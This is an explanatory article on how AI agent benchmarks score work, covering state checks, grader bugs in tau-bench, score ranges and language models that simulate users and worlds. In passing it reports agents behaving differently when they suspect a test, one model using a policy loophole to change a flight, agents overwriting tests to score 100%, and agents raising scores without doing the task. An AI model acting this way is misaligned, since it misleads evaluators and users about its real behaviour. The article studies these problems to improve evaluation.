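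The wider test used one model and 96 questions about a simulated company. On two of the three types of question, the model's answers scored higher when it had no documents, which makes the results hard to interpret. Checking the route an agent takes is a sensible way to test whether it respects privacy or confidentiality, but Flynt's results are only weak evidence of how well GroundEval does this.

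### What the records leave out

A matching database doesn't guarantee good service. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could break the shop's rules by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm it, and still pass. A rude agent could pass as well. Developers can add a judge for conditions that depend on wording, though it checks only the conditions that someone has written down. Hsu and Lu used such a judge in 252 trials of their own environment, and in ten of them the database was correct but the judge recorded a failure.

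Records can expose a false claim about something they contain, such as the hotel booking, but they are less useful for judging honesty in general. In Vending-Bench 2, a lie that persuades a supplier to lower a price raises the balance just as honest bargaining would. *AutoVend* (2026), another vending benchmark, notes that final results alone reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

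A state check can measure little of a document's quality. A simulator could record that the transport department received a ten-page bus report on time, but not whether the argument was sound. A developer could simulate ten years of the city's bus service under the report's recommendation. But the score would then depend on the simulator's assumptions about battery prices and passenger numbers, which are much of what the report is supposed to assess.

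Success in a simulator may also not carry over to the real world, partly because agents sometimes behave differently when they suspect a test. In November 2026, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* relayed a post by Andon Labs about Claude Fable 5.2, which ranked 12th on Vending-Bench 2. The model recognised the benchmark and recalled details from its paper. It suspected that complaints and supplier failures were part of the test, and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. Its balance may therefore be a poor guide to how it would run a business it believed was real.

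Andon Labs also lets models run real businesses, and the early results are poor. In *Vending-Bench*, a conference talk, its co-founder Petersson (2026) reports that a Stockholm café run by Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about $6,000 before fixed costs. A San Francisco store run by a series of Claude models took in $17,194 in revenue between March and June, while the models cost $15,744 to run. One of those models, Opus 4.7, made over $10,000 in the simulator. On Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, where models invent and run their own businesses, one had made four sales and lost $177 by early December 2026, and another had made two sales and lost $503.

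A shop with rent and staff is a harder business than a vending machine, so these losses don't prove that the simulated scores are meaningless. There are also too few real businesses to show whether models with higher simulated balances earn more. Results at the café seemed to improve when GPT-5.5 replaced Gemini, but Gemini ran it during the unusual publicity of the opening, and nobody can rerun those months with GPT-5.5.

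Petersson's team is trying to get around this by copying real situations into simulations. On one of its radio stations, Gemini had played a Nazi-era marching song at a listener's request. The team replayed the request 25 times for each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 refused every time.

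## Errors in the code that checks the simulator

In the hotel test, the booking database records exactly what the agent changed. But the score also depends on the code that compares this record with the expected one, and that code can have bugs.

In software testing, a *test oracle* is whatever decides whether a program has behaved correctly. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines the *oracle problem* as the challenge of telling correct behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input. Cem Kaner's *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* describes oracles as useful but fallible tools that can be wrong in two ways. In a *miss*, or false pass, a faulty program passes, and in a *false alarm*, or false fail, a sound one fails.

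A state check is a test oracle for agents. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) points out that benchmark developers treat this code as the definition of success and therefore don't test it. If the code is wrong, the rest of the benchmark is unlikely to reveal the error.

### An agent that does nothing

Suppose a guest asks to cancel a non-refundable booking and get her money back. The hotel's policy forbids this, so a correct agent looks up the booking, explains the policy and changes nothing. The expected final database is the same as the starting one. An agent that crashes before its first message also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes.

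Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found many such tasks in tau-bench, which compares databases in this way. They measured how two useless agents would score:

| Agent | Airline tasks passed | Retail tasks passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does nothing | 38% | 6% |
| Replies with the entire database | 40% | 9.6% |

The idle agent narrowly beat GPT-4o on the airline tasks. It is also perfectly consistent, so its pass^k is 38% for any k, while a real agent's usually falls as k grows. Requiring certain text in the reply doesn't always prevent undeserved passes, because the text can be as simple as "4", which an agent that prints the whole database will probably include.

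The idle agent passes 19 of the 50 airline tasks (38%), which makes other agents' scores harder to interpret. An agent that passes 25 might have passed those 19 and only six of the other 31. The 38% doesn't measure how much tau-bench inflates a real agent's score, because an agent that reads the policy and refuses the request deserves to pass. Developers could report results on the 19 tasks and the other 31 separately, or add a check that the agent looked up the booking and told the customer why it refused.

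### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues included the idle agent in their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which draws on 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience. Under the checklist, a benchmark has *task validity* if an agent can complete a task exactly when it has the ability the task is supposed to test. It has *outcome validity* if the grader passes an agent exactly when the agent has completed the task.

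For state checks, the checklist has three requirements:

- The expected states include every state that a successful agent could leave behind.
- The check also covers records that the agent should have left alone.
- The required state is complex enough that a trivial or random change is unlikely to produce it.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks in 2025. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and eight didn't acknowledge weaknesses in their design. The table shows some of the measured effects.

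| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on websites) | The grader counts a delay command in the database log even if the command never ran | 32.5 points too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Live websites changed after release, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low |
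| WebArena (tasks on websites) | Text matching ignores extra content, and a judge accepts some wrong or empty answers | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |

The OSWorld figure equals the share of broken tasks, so it is probably the most an agent could lose. An agent that would have failed some of those tasks anyway would lose less. OSWorld's state checks cover only the records that the task concerns, so an agent could do unrelated damage and still pass. In SWE-Lancer, a set of software jobs, agents could overwrite the tests and score 100%.

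These errors are far larger than the gaps that usually separate leading models, but most are simple to fix. CVE-Bench had an unintended route to a server that agents were supposed to reach through an attack. Blocking that route lowered success rates by 10 points.

### Correct results that the reference leaves out

A benchmark can also reject good work because its author expected a different result. BIRD tests whether agents can turn questions into database queries by comparing the result of the agent's query with that of a reference query. One question asks for details of the country with the smallest population. If two countries tie, one reasonable query returns both and another returns only one. Zhu and colleagues consider both queries correct, but BIRD accepts only the one whose result matches the reference.

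The airline task that Claude Opus 4.5 failed by finding a loophole is harder to classify. The airline's policy prohibited changes to basic economy flights, and the expected response was a refusal. According to Anthropic's system card, as quoted in the blog post *Claude Opus 4.5*, the model got round the rule either by cancelling the booking and making a new one, or by upgrading the passenger to a cabin class that allowed changes and then changing the flight.

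An airline might not want its agent to do this, even if the customer is better off. When Anthropic rewrote the policy to forbid every route to a modification, the model stopped using the loophole. The grader had therefore enforced a restriction that was intended but missing from the original policy. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) advises developers to score the task they stated. By that standard the failure was a false fail, although it may be better to rewrite the policy than to change the expected state.

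### A grader that overwrote the agent's work

Chen found a less visible error while studying whether agents do worse when the simulated customer writes in Chinese. The study used 30 of tau-bench's retail tasks, two customer languages, six models as the customer, four agents and three repetitions, for a total of 4,320 trials. Scoring went wrong in four steps:

1. When a conversation ended, tau-bench's reward function recorded a hash of the agent's final database.
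2. It reset the database and carried out the reference actions to find the expected hash.
3. It compared the two hashes and returned the correct score, but it left the reference solution in the database.
4. Chen's own software later scored the trial again. It read the reference solution as if it were the agent's work, compared it with the expected result and found a match.

An agent that said goodbye without changing anything passed the database check this way. Chen's mistake was reading the database a second time. The missing restore is a defect in tau-bench, but it didn't affect tau-bench's own software, which uses the score from step 3 and doesn't read the database again. Chen therefore doesn't claim that the software's scores are too high.

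Chen couldn't repeat the trials exactly, because the model provider offered no way to control the models' random choices. But the transcripts contained every tool call, so Chen ran the calls again on clean databases and checked the final states. All 33,402 tool results matched the originals character for character. Another 137 trials had ended at the step limit without triggering the faulty code, and each received its original verdict in the replay.

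The number of database passes fell from 4,194 to 2,883. Overall success, which also requires the right words in the replies, fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. No trial changed from a fail to a pass.

| Agent | Success as first recorded | Corrected success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% |

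After the correction, DeepSeek fell from first to third. Its original lead over Qwen3.7-Plus was 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. With the corrected scores, DeepSeek trailed Qwen3.7-Plus by 8.8 points (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 15.6). The top two corrected scores are too close to show which agent is better. The results cover only 30 tasks, so they are stronger evidence about the grading error than about the models.

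Correcting a grader's errors doesn't always change a ranking in a meaningful way. SWE-bench Verified grades software repairs with code tests, which accept some faulty repairs. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research that found 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong as a result. But *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) found that correcting the errors reordered neighbouring agents in the top ten no more than deleting a random sixth of each agent's passes did. Those agents' scores were so close that almost any change could reorder them.

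### Testing the grader

Chen wrote eight checks for graders. Three use trials whose correct verdict is already known:

- An idle agent must fail. So must an agent that says the required words without making the required changes.
- The reference solution must pass.
- A reply with an accepted alternative spelling of the required text must pass.

The other five make sure that scoring doesn't alter what it scores:

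- Scoring a trial leaves the database unchanged.
- Scoring the same trial twice gives the same verdict and leaves the same database.
- The order in which the grader scores trials doesn't affect their verdicts.
- If the grader crashes halfway through, it restores the database and reports the error.
- After a conversation ends, the database still contains what the agent left there.

The last check would have caught the missing restore. On the guest's non-refundable booking, the idle-agent check would raise an alarm even if the code worked as intended, because the expected database is the same whether the agent properly refuses or does nothing. The alarm would still be useful, since the task needs another check.

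To find out how well the checks work, Chen planted seven kinds of defect in graders. One kind makes the grader pass every agent, and another makes it ignore the database. Chen made 21 versions of these defects and tried each on tau-bench's retail grader, its airline grader and a small artificial benchmark. In 57 of the 63 combinations, tests confirmed that the defect changed the grader's behaviour. The eight checks caught 54 of the 57, including some of every kind, and raised no false alarms on the repaired grader.

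The three misses all involved the same defect, a grader that hides its own crash. The crash check detected no error and recorded itself as not applicable. The idle-agent check was the most useful, with 15 detections that no other check made. The reference-solution check made no unique detections, although it is still reassuring when an independent check gives the same result.

Chen wrote both the defects and the checks, so catching 54 out of 57 defects is weak evidence of how many unknown errors the checks would find. The two tau-bench graders also use the same scoring code. The method didn't transfer to AppWorld when Chen tried it. Testing whether the reference solution passes requires the final state it produces, but AppWorld creates that state only inside its own software, and Chen couldn't rebuild it from the recorded calls. The study therefore has no detection rate for AppWorld.

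### Tools that don't do what they report

A sound grader can still produce a wrong score if the simulator's tools are faulty. tau2-bench's telecom simulator has a tool that adds mobile data to a customer's phone line. Its description says the line must be active, but the code that should enforce this is switched off. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports a test in which the tool added 40 GB to a suspended line and charged the customer $80.

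They then built 1,120 test runs in which an agent adds data to a suspended line. The grader passed every run when the tool was faulty and failed the same runs after they repaired the tool. But none of the benchmark's reference solutions reaches this defect, and the test runs don't show how often real agents do, so its effect on published scores is unknown.

MedAgentBench, a benchmark with simulated patient records, has a more basic problem. When an agent tries to change a record, the software reports that it accepted and executed the request, but the record doesn't change. The paper describes this as a deliberate simplification, but the agent's instructions don't mention it. The grader checks the request's contents and treats the success message as evidence, so it measures whether the agent sent the right request. A careful agent that looked up the record afterwards might wrongly conclude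 that it had failed.

Bellibatlu and colleagues found seven defective tools among the 34 they examined in four benchmarks. Their automatic checker missed most of the defects they planted to test it, so the tools may contain others. Chen's checks might miss such defects too, because a grader can handle the database correctly even when a tool has written the wrong data to it.

### Reporting a score as a range

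Sometimes the stored records don't show whether a trial succeeded. The simulator may have crashed before it saved the final database, for instance. Gao and Zhou (2026), in *Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?*, propose sorting completed trials into three groups, according to whether the records support the benchmark's claim of success, contradict it or are insufficient to decide. If P is the number of supported passes, U the number of unknowns and N the number of trials, the score becomes a range:

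$$\left[\frac{P}{N},\ \frac{P+U}{N}\right]$$

Suppose that 100 hotel trials have 60 supported passes, 30 failures and 10 unknowns. The success rate is between 60% and 70%, depending on how many of the unknown trials succeeded. Leaving out the unknowns would give 60 out of 90, or 67%, and hide the missing evidence. The range covers only the uncertainty from missing evidence, so it is not a confidence interval. With 100 trials, chance adds a standard error of about 5 points.

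Gao and Zhou applied this to five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Reported score | Range that the records support | Unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 61.0% | 15.9–65.9% | 50.0% |
| AgentDojo (usefulness and security) | 80.7% | 63.7–80.3% | 16.7% |
| tau3-bench, retail tasks | 77.0% | 70.7–71.0% | 0.3% |
| AppWorld | 73.3% | 73.3% | 0% |
| MiniWoB (small web tasks) | 40.0% | 39.3% | 0% |

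In AndroidWorld, half the records lack enough information about the phone's final state, so the reported 61% could be about right or far too high. In tau3-bench, only one of the 300 records is incomplete, but in 24 the score conflicts with the recorded actions. For example, some trials passed even though a required action had failed. The reported 77% is therefore about six points above the range, and more complete records would hardly change that.

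Ranges also make it harder to benefit from missing evidence. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) tests how well online shops work with AI shopping agents and uses similar ranges. Two shops each scored 50 on the tests the agents could complete. One blocked the agents from its offer and policy pages, so only 15% of its tests had a result, and its range was 7.5 to 92.5. The other had results for 90% of its tests and a range of 45 to 55.

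The width of the range depends partly on what developers save. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* tested this by removing the screenshots from records of computer tasks. Two model judges then changed 12 and 13 verdicts respectively, and found only about half as many of the benchmark's false fails. *AgentEval* (2026) links each verdict to the versions of the evidence and grading rules behind it. If either changes, the system keeps the old verdict but marks it as unfit for current use.

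A narrow range can still be wrong if the written checklist of what counts as success is flawed or the tools record events incorrectly. AppWorld's reported score matched its range exactly, but Gao and Zhou note that stricter checks revealed blind spots in its grader.

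## When a language model plays the world or the user

State checks need a simulator, which someone has to program. Programming one for AppWorld's nine apps took about 100,000 lines of code and 14 months, according to *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026). Other kinds of work are harder to simulate than email. *OCCUBENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that no public test environment exists for emergency triage, customs processing or nuclear safety alerts.

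Some developers therefore have a language model play the world. To simulate a hotel, for example, a developer describes its rooms, policies and booking tools in a few pages instead of programming them, and the model writes a response to each of the agent's tool calls.

The drawback is that a model now writes the recorded state. In the hotel task, the model could confirm the agent's update to the special requests field and later describe the field as empty, or reject the update under a policy the hotel doesn't have. A grader that relied on this record would fail an agent that had done the job.

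### Simulated customers

tau-bench keeps its database in code but already uses a model for one part of the world, the customer. In the hotel task, this *user simulator* would know the booking reference and the guest's wish for a quiet room, and reveal them during the conversation. It can't edit the database, but what it tells the agent affects what the agent does.

The choice of model to play the user can change the agent's score. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri et al., 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on a set of retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. With GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Kimi-K2-Thinking as customers, the agent succeeded about 67–71% of the time. But replacing Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 changed the success rate by nearly 9 points. A company that upgraded its simulated customer could easily mistake such a shift for a change in its agent.

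They also compared simulated customers with people. For participants in the United States, the calibration error was 15.1. This error measures the gap between success rates with simulated customers and with human ones, so zero would be a perfect match.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 user simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tau-bench tasks, with the same agent. The simulators behaved more alike than the people did. They were also more cooperative, giving more information at the start and objecting less often when a conversation went wrong. Many also rated the agent more generously. A hotel guest who opens with her booking reference and exact request is probably easier to help than one who writes "my room is noisy" and gets annoyed by questions. The paper still recommends simulators for quick, repeatable comparisons of models, but says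 claims about real users need separate tests with people.

An overly friendly simulated user may still produce the right ranking if it treats every agent the same way. The ranking is less likely to be right if the simulated user favours one agent, and a biased one can sound just as natural as a fair one. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) reports a test in which researchers altered a simulated user to give one chosen agent more favourable feedback. This shifted the agents' scores and ranks, but none of three existing methods for checking user simulators detected it.

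### A database that a model keeps

Chuang and colleagues, who work at PayPal, use models for the tools and the database as well as the customer. Their method, *proxy state-based evaluation*, has five parts:

1. The *scenario* is a written description of the task. It gives the customer's goal and private facts, the starting records, the expected final records and the way the agent should behave.
2. The *user simulator* plays the customer for up to ten turns.
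3. *Tool simulators* answer the agent's calls from the current records. Their instructions forbid them to invent anything.
4. The *state tracker* rereads the whole transcript after each call and writes out the current records. It enters a change only if the tool reported success.
5. The *judge* compares the final records and the agent's messages with the scenario. If the task failed, it also decides whether the agent or the simulated customer was at fault.

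In one scenario by Chuang and colleagues, a customer has $100 in her account and wants white running shoes that she can afford. If her balance is too low, the agent should add money in increments of $200 but not buy anything yet. The only running shoes cost $139. The expected final state is therefore a balance of $300 and no purchase.

The scenario also says that the agent shouldn't show her any shoes, because they cost more than her $100 balance. But after the agent adds $200, she can afford the $139 pair, so showing it to her would seem to be what she asked for. A judge that followed the scenario would fail an agent that did this. A written scenario can therefore contain the same kind of mistake as the reference actions in a coded benchmark.

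On the 51 test scenarios, the simulated tools invented facts in 1.33% of trials and the simulated customer did so in 0.67%. These rates are low, but a second model judge counted the errors. The rate for tools rose to 3.61% when GPT-4o replaced a stronger model as state tracker, and both rates rose steadily as more facts were removed from the scenarios. Three people checked 50 of the state tracker's updates and found 92% of them correct.

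Chuang and colleagues report that their judges agree with people over 90% of the time. Their appendix gives a lower figure for the most important question, whether the agent achieved the goal. Two experts and the judge all gave the same answer in 82.7% of conversations, compared with 94.7% for each of the two questions about invented facts. Three-way agreement is a strict measure, so the judge may agree with each expert individually more than 90% of the time. But the three figures average 90.7%, which may be where the claim comes from. The figures are also hard to reconcile with the stated sample of 50 conversations, because each conversation should count for two percentage points and every result should be an even whole number.

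The scores depend on which models run the simulation. When Chuang and colleagues changed the simulators and used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, five agents' scores fell by 5 to 12 points. But the agents' ranking did not change, either in that test or when Gemini played every role, so the ranking seems more reliable than the scores.

### Invented rooms and missing records

*OCCUBENCH* has 382 tasks from 100 professional scenarios. It has no state tracker, so the simulator has to work out the current state from the starting records and the conversation so far. Hu and colleagues tested eight agents with three models as the simulator. The table shows four of the agents.

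| Agent | Gemini 3 Flash as simulator | Qwen 3.5 Plus as simulator | GPT-5.2 as simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.6% | 74.3% | 42.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 66.2% | 33.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64.1% | 52.4% | 23.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 53.9% | 54.7% | 25.4% |
| Average of all eight | 67.9% | 63.4% | 29.3% |

GPT-5.2 was the best agent but the worst simulator. The comparison favours Gemini, because Hu and colleagues used it to build the tasks and removed those that agents couldn't solve in its simulation. But Qwen had the same disadvantage as GPT-5.2, and its average was only 4.5 points below Gemini's.

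Hu and colleagues give three examples of what went wrong when GPT-5.2 simulated the world for Claude Opus 4.6:

- *An invented entity.* In a hospital task, the agent had to discharge a patient and move another into the vacated room. The simulator invented two empty rooms, and the agent put the patient in one of them.
- *An omitted entity.* The agent had to pass an urgent ticket to a database specialist. The simulator left the specialist off the staff list, so the agent chose a manager.
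- *An invented rule.* The agent tried to authorise a return. The simulator refused because a 30-day window had passed, although the task didn't call for this check.

They blame the simulator for all three failures, but only the last is clearly its fault. In the first, the agent's instructions said to use the vacated room, so a careful agent would have ignored the rooms the simulator invented. In the log of the second, the agent asked for staff at tier 3 or above, which would correctly exclude a tier 2 specialist. In the successful run with Gemini, it had asked for tier 2 or above. Even with both logs, it is hard to tell the simulator's mistakes from the agent's.

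The Gemini and Qwen simulators rank 24 of the 28 pairs of agents in the same order. Hu and colleagues conclude that a capable simulator gives reliable rankings, and describe the four disagreements as small gaps between mid-ranked models. But in one of those four pairs, Kimi leads MiniMax by 10 points with one simulator and trails it by 2 with the other. The faulty GPT-5.2 simulator also agrees with Gemini on 21 of the 28 pairs, so high agreement doesn't show that a simulator is sound.

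*OCCUBENCH* cannot measure how often simulators make mistakes, because it has no correct responses to compare with. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 400 tool calls from 167 coded environments. The model is given the records before the call, the call and the tool's code, and it predicts the tool's reply and any changes to the records. The researchers then run the code to get the correct answer.

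The seven models tested got the records right 99–100% of the time when a call should change nothing, but only 10–23% of the time when it should change something. The table shows the results for GLM-5, which predicted replies best.

| Changes to the records | Reply correct | Records correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 77% | 100% |
| 1 | 96% | 64% |
| 2 | 92% | 24% |
| 3 | 90% | 28% |
| 4 | 86% | 22% |
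| 5 | 90% | 2% |
| 6 | 60% | 4% |
| 7–12 | 70% | 28% |

The partial recovery in the last row comes mostly from repetitive updates, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar. The gap between the two columns is a bigger problem for grading. With five changes, GLM-5 usually gives the right reply but almost never the right records. A hotel agent would see a reply confirming its request and have no reason to try again, but the grader would read an incorrect record.

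The models made the same kinds of error as GPT-5.2 in *OCCUBENCH*. When asked to analyse Toyota's shares, DeepSeek-V3.2 reported that it had analysed two companies and added a full record for Sony. It also rejected three wildlife sightings as duplicates within one minute, though the sightings were more than 11 days apart. Three other models rejected the same sightings because they wrongly treated valid latitudes as invalid. In failures on calls with at least three changes, models also left out new records in 68–79% of the cases that required them.

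The test is stricter than most simulations need. In one login task, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B identified all five fields that should change, but failed because a timestamp was 34 seconds off. Only running the code could supply the exact time. Such values appear in 23–28% of the failures on calls with at least three changes, so they can't explain most of those failures. The main results also come from models answering without extended reasoning, but the models still got only 19–25% of the changed records right when they used it.

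### Two lamps in Cairo

A developer can use code to track time and money and a language model to simulate the rest. *Memphis* (Ahmed and Khalil, 2026) simulates part of a city this way, starting from a real attempt at the same task.

In October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol directed two human workers in Cairo by chat for five shifts. Its task was to build as many USB desk lamps as it could from components, with a budget of 7,000 Egyptian pounds. By the third shift it had one working lamp. A worker had bought an LED module and cables, a technician next door to the shop had wired them for 50 pounds, and a phone stand costing 180 pounds held the light.

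More lamps needed more stands, but Sol only ever bought one of the five in the shop. It spent 865 pounds on rides alone to send parts for six more lights to a technician 75 minutes away. The second and last lamp stood on a support made of card. A worker's first request to a shop for an item failed in 12 of 19 cases, but Ahmed and Khalil conclude that Sol's own decisions did more than the shops did to limit it to two lamps.

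They turned the first two shifts into a simulation called Memphis. They first wrote it entirely in code, but every round of checks revealed a new problem. One simulated worker, for example, kept searching an area after the agent had called him off. Each repair needed its own exception, and some exceptions caused new faults. They then had another copy of Sol, the *world model*, simulate the workers, shops and traffic, and kept about 2,000 lines of code for the few things a model does badly.

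At first, the world model was inconsistent and too generous. In one trial, it decided that the workers couldn't find the delivery address, so 14 finished lamps never arrived. In another, the workers found it without trouble. In an early version, untested lamps made from light strips and tubes of card worked every time. Ahmed and Khalil made two main changes:

- A *facts file* fixes what the world model is most likely to need before each trial begins. Anything the real workers saw stays the same, so the phone shop always has five folding stands. For things nobody saw, such as other shops' stock, software draws plausible values for each of five versions of the city. The world model may not add shops, prices or services.
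- *Sampled setbacks* make the city about as difficult as the real one. The world model has instructions to let shops and rides go wrong at the rates counted in the real chats. For the workers' mistakes, software decides at random when each one happens and what kind it is. When the world model chose the mistakes itself, it picked only minor ones, such as late reports.

At the deadline, a third copy of Sol acts as the judge. It reads the world model's notes, lists the lamps that reached the client and checks each against a written standard. For example, a lamp must stand firmly and light an area the size of an A4 sheet well enough to read by. The lamps are simulated, so the judge uses the recorded parts and connections to work out whether each one would light.

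The table gives the average number of lamps delivered per trial, with 95% intervals across the five cities. Sol ran once per city and condition, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ran three times.

| Agent | Without a hint | With a hint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.0 (0.0 to 2.6) | 9.2 (7.4 to 11.2) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.2 (1.3 to 2.9) | 4.6 (2.0 to 7.2) |

The hint is a one-page note, like one a previous manager might leave, explaining where to buy parts, who can wire them and what earlier managers got wrong. Sol's improvement shows that the task is possible in the simulator, and that Sol does badly without the hint largely because it doesn't know these things. Opus's smaller improvement is weak evidence that it is a worse manager, because Ahmed and Khalil wrote the hint around Sol's mistakes and ran the two agents in different software. Opus's average with the hint also varied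 from 1.6 to 6.2 across its three rounds.

Without the hint, the agents often repeated the real attempt's mistakes. Ahmed and Khalil found that in 11 of its 15 trials, Opus stopped looking for stands or lights while more were still available. They acknowledge that some of this resemblance comes from the simulation's design. Stands are scarce in the simulation because they were scarce for the workers in Cairo, so an agent that makes the same choices as Sol will run into the same problems.

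### Checking the simulated city

A separate copy of Opus audited every trial. It read each exchange with the world model and checked whether the simulator or the judge had changed the number of lamps. Of Sol's ten final trials, the auditor rated seven fair, two mostly fair and one partly fair. In the partly fair trial, a simulated technician refused work that the facts file allowed, and the auditor estimated a chance of about 45% that the agent got fewer lamps as a result.

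Ahmed and Khalil had set conditions for when to stop changing the simulator, and the 18th round was the first to meet them. They used the same five cities throughout, so the simulator may work less well in a new city.

A reviewer also checked four of the audits by hand and agreed with three of their verdicts. Of the audits' 19 findings, the reviewer accepted 13 and rejected five. The remaining one described a real error but misjudged its effect on the number of lamps. The reviewer accepted all 12 findings about inconsistent records or bookkeeping, but only one of the six claims that the simulation had been too easy. The auditor therefore seems better at finding contradictions than at judging what is realistic. The sample is small, and the reviewer had help from another language model.

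An audit mainly checks a trial against the facts file, so it can't show whether the file resembles Cairo. To test that, Ahmed and Khalil compared how often things went wrong in the real attempt and in Sol's ten final trials. Copies of Opus classified the simulated events, and a hand check of 14 of their decisions confirmed 13. The table shows five of the eight rates, and some of the real counts are approximate.

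| Event | Real attempt | Simulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First request for an item fails | 12 of 19 (63%) | 289 of 348 (83%) |
| Long car ride takes longer than the app's estimate | 4 of 6 (67%) | 44 of 44 (100%) |
| Technician or shop misses a promised wiring time | 3 of 5 (60%) | 6 of 26 (23%) |
| Seller's description of an item is wrong | 4 of 9 (44%) | 10 of 38 (26%) |
| Worker's photo needs a redo or a question | 9 of 53 (17%) | 47 of 330 (14%) |

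The first two setbacks are more frequent in the simulation, which makes it harder than Cairo was. For the other six, the 90% intervals overlap. This is only mildly reassuring, because an interval based on five real cases is wide enough to overlap with almost any other.

The missed wiring times show the problem. The intervals for missed times overlap (27–85% and 13–39%), but the simulated technicians who did the wiring kept all 20 of their promises. All six missed times came from one shop that withdrew its offer to do the work. This happened because the facts file mistakenly allowed only one technician, on the other side of the city, to be late. No audit could have caught the mistake, because each simulated technician followed the file exactly.

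The mistake favoured the hinted plan, which relies on a technician. Ahmed and Khalil estimated the effect by adding delays to the records of Sol's hinted trials. Delays of 30 to 60 minutes would mean about 0.04 fewer lamps per trial, because most of the work was finished days before the workers collected it. If work due on the day of collection were about two hours late, the loss would be 1.2 to 2.3 lamps. Both estimates ignore any lamps after the ninth, so they may be too low.

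### How small errors add up

Ahmed and Khalil also prove a limit on how much a simulator's errors can change an agent's average score. It is a version of the *simulation lemma*, a result from 2002:

$$\left|J_P(\pi) - J_{\hat{P}}(\pi)\right| \le R_{\max} \left(\varepsilon_0 + \varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_{H-1}\right)$$

- π is the agent, J_P(π) is its average score in the real world, and J_P̂(π) is its average score in the simulator.
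- R_max is the highest possible score, which in Memphis is the largest number of lamps the budget can buy.
- H is the number of steps in a trial, and t counts them from zero.
- ε_t is the simulator's error at step t, averaged over the situations that this agent would reach in the real world. In any one situation, the error is the largest difference between the probabilities that the real world and the simulator give to any possible next event. If a real shop has a stand in stock 60% of the time, the simulated shop has one 50% of the time, and nothing else differs, the error is 0.1.

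In the proof, a real trial and a simulated one run side by side, with their chance events matched as often as possible. As long as these events match, the agent sees the same things and acts the same way in both trials. The chance that the trials first diverge at a given step is at most the average error at that step, so the chance that they diverge at all is at most the sum of these errors. If they diverge, their scores can differ by at most R_max.

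Sol's final trials took between 137 and 255 calls to the world model, so suppose a trial has 200 steps, with an error of 0.1% at each. The errors sum to 200 × 0.001, or 0.2, so the average score could be off by up to 20% of the maximum. If the budget could buy at most 15 lamps, that would be three lamps, more than either agent delivered on average without the hint. With an error of 1% per step, the sum is 2, and the bound is too loose to be useful because it allows a shift of twice the maximum score, and no two scores can be that far apart.

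Ahmed and Khalil did not estimate the errors at each step, so the bound gives no margin of error for the 9.2 lamps or any other score. Taken literally, it would probably be useless for any simulated conversation. The comparison includes the exact text of every message, so a simulated shopkeeper who words his answers differently from a real one adds to the error, even if the wording doesn't affect the agent. The bound also assumes that any mismatch makes the score as wrong as it can be, though in practice many would have little effect on it.

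The bound is more useful for showing which errors matter. Each one counts only as often as the agent reaches the situation where it occurs, which is a good reason to build a simulator from an agent's own attempt. Ahmed and Khalil divide the errors into three kinds:

- The world model departs from the facts it was given. Audits can catch this.
- The facts rest on too few observations. More real attempts would help, but slowly. To know within 10 points how often technicians are late would take about 65 cases, or 13 attempts like this one.
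- The agent enters a situation that nobody observed in Cairo. None of their checks measures this error.

The third kind could be large. Some entries in the world model's log named a business that neither Sol nor the workers had dealt with in the real attempt. With the hint, these were about a quarter of the entries that named any business, compared with about a third without it. The share was higher for Opus, so its scores probably depend more on guesses about the city than Sol's do.

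Ahmed and Khalil acknowledge that they have no evidence that an agent's score in Memphis predicts its performance with real people. Their only real attempt for comparison lasted five shifts instead of two, and Sol was set to reason for longer. A proper test would have several agents manage real workers on the same task, then check whether the agents that deliver more lamps in the simulator also deliver more in reality.

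## How agents raise a score without doing the task

The bound on Memphis's errors weights each error by how often the agent encounters it. An agent trying to score well may encounter some errors very often because they raise its score.

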